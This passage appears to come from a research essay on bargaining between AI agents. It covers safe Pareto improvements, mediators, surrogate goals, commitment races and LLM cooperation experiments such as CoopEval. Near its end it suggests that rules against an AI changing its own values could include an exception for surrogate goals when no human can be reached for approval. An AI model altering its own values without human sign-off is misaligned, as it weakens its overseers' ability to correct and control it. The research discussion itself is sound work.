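The argument depends on which outcomes each agent can safely add to its set. Alice adds every outcome that gives Bob 0 and her anything from 0 to 100. Bob gets no more from any of these than from giving her everything, so she isn't rewarding him for holding out. Bob likewise adds every outcome that gives Alice 0 and him anything from 0 to 100. Even if they would accept no other outcomes, both sets include the outcome where each gets 0.

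Alice has a reason not to also add the even split. If she did, the selection function could choose it even if Bob would have accepted an outcome much better for her. Bob might also remove the outcomes she likes best from his own set, since he would no longer need them to avoid a fight.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that even with more rounds of renegotiation, each of which must improve on the last, agents may finish barely above the minimum. If Alice expects Bob to concede almost everything in the final round, her best plan is to offer him tiny improvements until then. If Bob expects the same of her, both end up with little more than 0. The guarantee limits the damage from a clash, but the agents still compete over all 100 units.

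The minimum also depends on which outcomes are possible. In the original table, the agents could divide the resource only 50–50, 70–30 or 30–70, so each agent's worst efficient outcome gives it 30, and its minimum would be 30 instead of 0. They could implement this after a clash by taking 30 units each and discarding the other 40.

The guarantee helps much less with a clash over mediators. If every split is possible, the guaranteed minimum is still 0, and both agents already expect 44.3 units from direct bargaining. If the only efficient outcomes are the even-handed mediator and the two that give one agent 55 units, each agent's minimum is 45. They could get this by using the even-handed mediator one time in eight and bargaining directly otherwise. Each would gain only 0.7 units over direct bargaining alone, and would still get 5 units less than if they always used the even-handed mediator.

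### When a softer clash encourages higher demands

Agents may demand more if they expect a clash to be less harmful, much as insured drivers may take less care. The next table assumes that Alice and Bob can each demand 70 or hold back. It compares what they expect if they demand 70 as often as before, two times in seven, with what they expect in equilibrium once they adjust to the softer clash:

| Each agent's payoff after a clash | Expected payoff with demands unchanged | Chance of demanding 70 after adjusting | Expected payoff after adjusting |
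|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 44.3 | 28.6% | 44.3 |
| 0 | 45.9 | 40% | 42 |
| 30 | 48.4 | 100% | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 |

Raising the payoff from a clash always helps the agents if their demands stay the same. But if they adjust their demands, raising it from −20 to 0 leaves each of them 2.3 units worse off, because they clash in 16% of cases instead of 8.2%. Raising it to 30 leaves them even worse off. They do better than they did at −20 only if a clash gives each of them more than 44.3. The last row shows the original even-handed mediator, which can let both agents demand 70 without wasting anything.

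DiGiovanni's agenda proposes two possible tests of whether an agreement to soften clashes leads to higher demands. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not agreed to soften clashes. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not agree.

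An agent can satisfy participation independence but violate foreknowledge independence. Suppose Alice demands 60% whether or not Bob takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had she known that he wouldn't. The agents in the table can do the same. If each chooses its demand without seeing what the other has agreed to, neither can punish the other for agreeing. But both may still demand 70 more often because they expect an improvement to be available.

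Participation independence is enough to reassure Bob that agreeing won't weaken his position, but it doesn't ensure that the agents do better than in a world without safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni considers the case for requiring foreknowledge independence less clear, though some researchers think it is important. One advantage is that an agent that satisfies it doesn't demand more from counterparts that refuse to use the improvement, so it doesn't make conflict with them more likely.

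Another way to keep demands unchanged is to make a clash just as bad for the agents as before, and recover the wasted resources separately. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how agents could do this by selling a financial security to an outsider. Alice and Bob would agree to divide the resource peacefully whatever they demanded. If both demanded 70, they would pay the buyer a total of 140 units, 40 of which would have to come from elsewhere, leaving each with −20 as before.

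Since a clash occurs in 4 cases out of 49, the security is worth 140 × 4/49, or 11.4 units. If the buyer pays this in advance and the agents share it equally, each gains 5.7 units, which brings its expected payoff to exactly 50. The agents have no reason to demand more, because they face the same consequences as before.

The scheme requires that the agents make no commitments before the sale except to the scheme itself, because they could otherwise raise the price by making a clash more likely. An early commitment to demand 70 would break this condition. The agents also have to share the proceeds, and Alice might refuse to take part unless she gets 10.7 of the 11.4 units. That would give her an expected 55 units, the same as she would expect from a mediator that favours her. Selling the security would then replace the dispute over mediators with a dispute over the proceeds, with the same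 amount at stake.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested how hard it is to choose between safe Pareto improvements, using 50,000 randomly generated two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting players pay each other made these improvements available more often and increased the gains from them. It also tended to make it harder to agree on one, because payments let the players redistribute those gains. A mediator with more ways to help the agents may therefore make it harder for them to agree on how to use it.

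### The assumptions behind the guarantee

DiGiovanni lists three assumptions that the 2024 results rely on and that researchers need to relax or understand better. The first is that the agents commit simultaneously, without being able to influence one another's choices. This seriously limits the present argument, because sealed instructions to a mediator were supposed to create that simultaneity, and the race over mediators happens before the agents send any instructions. A guarantee that holds only if no agent can commit first cannot explain why agents would refrain from doing so.

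DiGiovanni replies that, in unpublished work, the core argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneity. He adds that this needs a more precise check, because making commitments at different times changes the incentives. He proposes research on agents that broadcast their commitments to influence others, and on more advanced agents that respond to both a commitment and the beliefs or decision theory behind it.

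Even with the guarantee, Alice can win the race by moving first. Suppose she commits to a program that demands 70 and, if Bob refuses, accepts 0 each. Bob gets 30 by giving way and 0 by refusing, so he gives way if he considers only his remaining options. But if he resists by refusing some of the time, the fallback reduces his average loss per demand from 11.1 units to 8.6. He must now refuse slightly more than two times in seven to make her demand unprofitable, instead of two in nine, but he loses 30 units per refusal instead of 50.

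The second assumption is that Alice believes her willingness to renegotiate won't make Bob bargain harder against her if he opts out. DiGiovanni defends this assumption on the grounds that Alice can offer her fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder against those who renegotiate. Bob would then lose the fallback by becoming more aggressive, which would defeat the purpose of doing so.

But Bob may not want the fallback. He might refuse to renegotiate and use a crude rule, such as always demanding 70 units from any agent willing to renegotiate. Alice would then get at most 30 units, compared with the 44.3 she expects if he treats her like anyone else. DiGiovanni acknowledges that agents might use such coarse information because they fear that looking more closely would let others exploit them. Bob's rule resembles the earlier case of an agent that takes willingness to mediate as a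 sign of weakness.

DiGiovanni also reports a flaw in the 2024 program for renegotiating over sets. The program offers the fallback to any agent that uses the same kind of program, however aggressively that agent renegotiates, so the agent has little to lose by being aggressive. Making the offer conditional appears to solve the problem, but researchers have not confirmed this formally.

The third assumption is that agents can verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances. Bob needs to know what Alice would have demanded if he had not agreed to renegotiate, and he can't learn this by observing her actual demand. This is harder than verifying a commitment to refuse, for which a simple lock may be enough.

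Surrogate goals might avoid this difficulty. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a version in which an agent cares as much about preventing some substitute harm as the original one. For example, Alice's developers could make her dislike the deletion of a worthless file as much as losing 20 units. Bob could then threaten to delete the file instead of starting a fight. Alice would be as likely to give way, but if she refused and Bob carried out the threat, her developers would lose nothing of value.

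Bob might only need to verify that Alice has the new goal and full authority to bargain, without inspecting her response to every possible commitment. Her developers also wouldn't have to judge how strong her bargaining position was before giving her the goal. But DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. If Alice chooses her demands before adopting the goal, she chooses them when she has nothing to lose from threats to the file. Developers who want to use surrogate goals would therefore have their own reason to hurry.

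Even if all three assumptions hold, an agent may have better options. DiGiovanni discusses a gap that Oesterheld identified in the original justification for safe Pareto improvements. An improvement that is better than an agent's default may not be better than every alternative to that default. Alice might prefer renegotiation to an ordinary demand for 70, but like an early commitment to a favourable mediator even more. The 2024 work tries to close this gap by finding improvements that apply to any program an agent might have chosen, including one that contains such a commitment. These improvements protect both agents if their commitments clash, but an agent can still gain by committing first if the other gives way.

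### Who would deploy such agents

A developer or customer usually chooses whether an agent is cooperative or stubborn. Madmon and Tennenholtz test their model of this choice on data from bargaining between language models. Two stakeholders each pick one of 13 language models to bargain for them, and the first stakeholder's language model makes the opening offer. The payoffs are averages over dozens of bargaining settings, which vary in how much the parties lose from delay, what they know and how they communicate.

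Without mediation, the game has one equilibrium. The first stakeholder picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gets about 0.047, and the second picks Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gets about 0.026, for a total of 0.073. Neither can do better by switching models if the other doesn't switch, even though other pairs of models would produce a higher total.

Madmon and Tennenholtz try two forms of mediation. In the first, the platform restricts both stakeholders to Google's Gemini models, excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the new equilibrium, one stakeholder chooses Gemini 1.5 Pro and the other chooses Gemini 2.0 Flash, and their total payoff rises by about 11.3%. Allowing Gemini 1.5 Flash as well would add a second equilibrium, in which both stakeholders choose it and their total payoff is lower than with no restriction.

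In the second form, the platform leaves all 13 models available but privately recommends one to each stakeholder. It offers vouchers that a stakeholder receives only if both stakeholders follow their recommendations. This raises the total payoff by about 29.6%. The vouchers cost the platform about 10% of the original total, so the net gain is closer to 20%.

These results show that a mediator can improve the choice of agents as well as the bargaining between them. The percentages refer to the sum of the stakeholders' payoffs, so they don't show that both stakeholders gain. Madmon and Tennenholtz concede that a party with an advantage in the unmediated game may lose power or payoff under mediation. They suggest that designers could require every party to be at least as well off, or penalise large individual losses.

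A dominant party that expects to lose from the platform's scheme has a reason to refuse before the platform introduces it. Vouchers give the party a reason to take part only if they are worth more than what it would give up. Requiring a Pareto improvement removes the party's reason to refuse outright, but it can still insist on most of the gain, because a Pareto improvement can give one side nearly everything as long as the other is no worse off.

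Madmon and Tennenholtz's data don't include agents designed to renegotiate, so they don't show whether stakeholders would choose such agents. The models in these equilibria also date from 2024 and early 2025. DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, unless earlier systems or developers have ruled them out by mistake. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safe Pareto improvements. It will also ask AI companies to avoid ruling out these improvements where this takes little effort. For example, a rule against an AI changing its own values could include an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach a human for approval.

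### Experiments with language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether language models will accept mediation when it is offered. The study tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where each player gains by leaving the others to cooperate. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points.

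In the mediation experiments, each model first proposed a mediator, which had to specify what it would do for every possible number of participants. The models then voted for the proposals they approved of, with ties broken at random. Finally, each model decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or play for itself. Tewolde and colleagues used the same procedure for contracts, which let players promise one another payments that depended on their actions.

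The next table rescales the payoffs so that 0 is what players get if nobody cooperates and 1 is what they get if everyone does. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which users gradually switch to the more successful models:

| Arrangement | Average payoff | Average after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
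| New partners with known histories | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mediation worked much better than having the models play without it, and competition between models strengthened it. This is some evidence that selfish agents will often accept a mediator. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs and what the other players would rationally do, so their cooperation didn't depend on goodwill.

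Some models benefited more than others. Under mediation, the Gemini models averaged more than 0.85, while the older GPT-4o averaged 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice but randomised anyway to remain unpredictable. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Claude's result varied widely, and Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes too generous. Still, the gap suggests that agents' interests can conflict even under a mechanism that increases their total payoff.

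The experiments don't test a race over mediators. A model could refuse to delegate, but only after everyone had proposed and voted, and it had no earlier chance to bind itself to refuse or to announce that it would accept only a mediator that favoured it. Tewolde and colleagues also note that everyone refusing to cooperate remains an equilibrium under every mechanism they tested, so the theory alone doesn't predict the success they observed.

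No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to give language models that earlier opportunity. A direct test could add a stage to the existing procedure in which each model can publish a binding condition before anyone proposes a mediator. It would also need a game like Chicken, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma a mediator that defects against outsiders already makes early refusal unprofitable. If a model didn't race there, that would be little evidence about what Alice or Bob would do.
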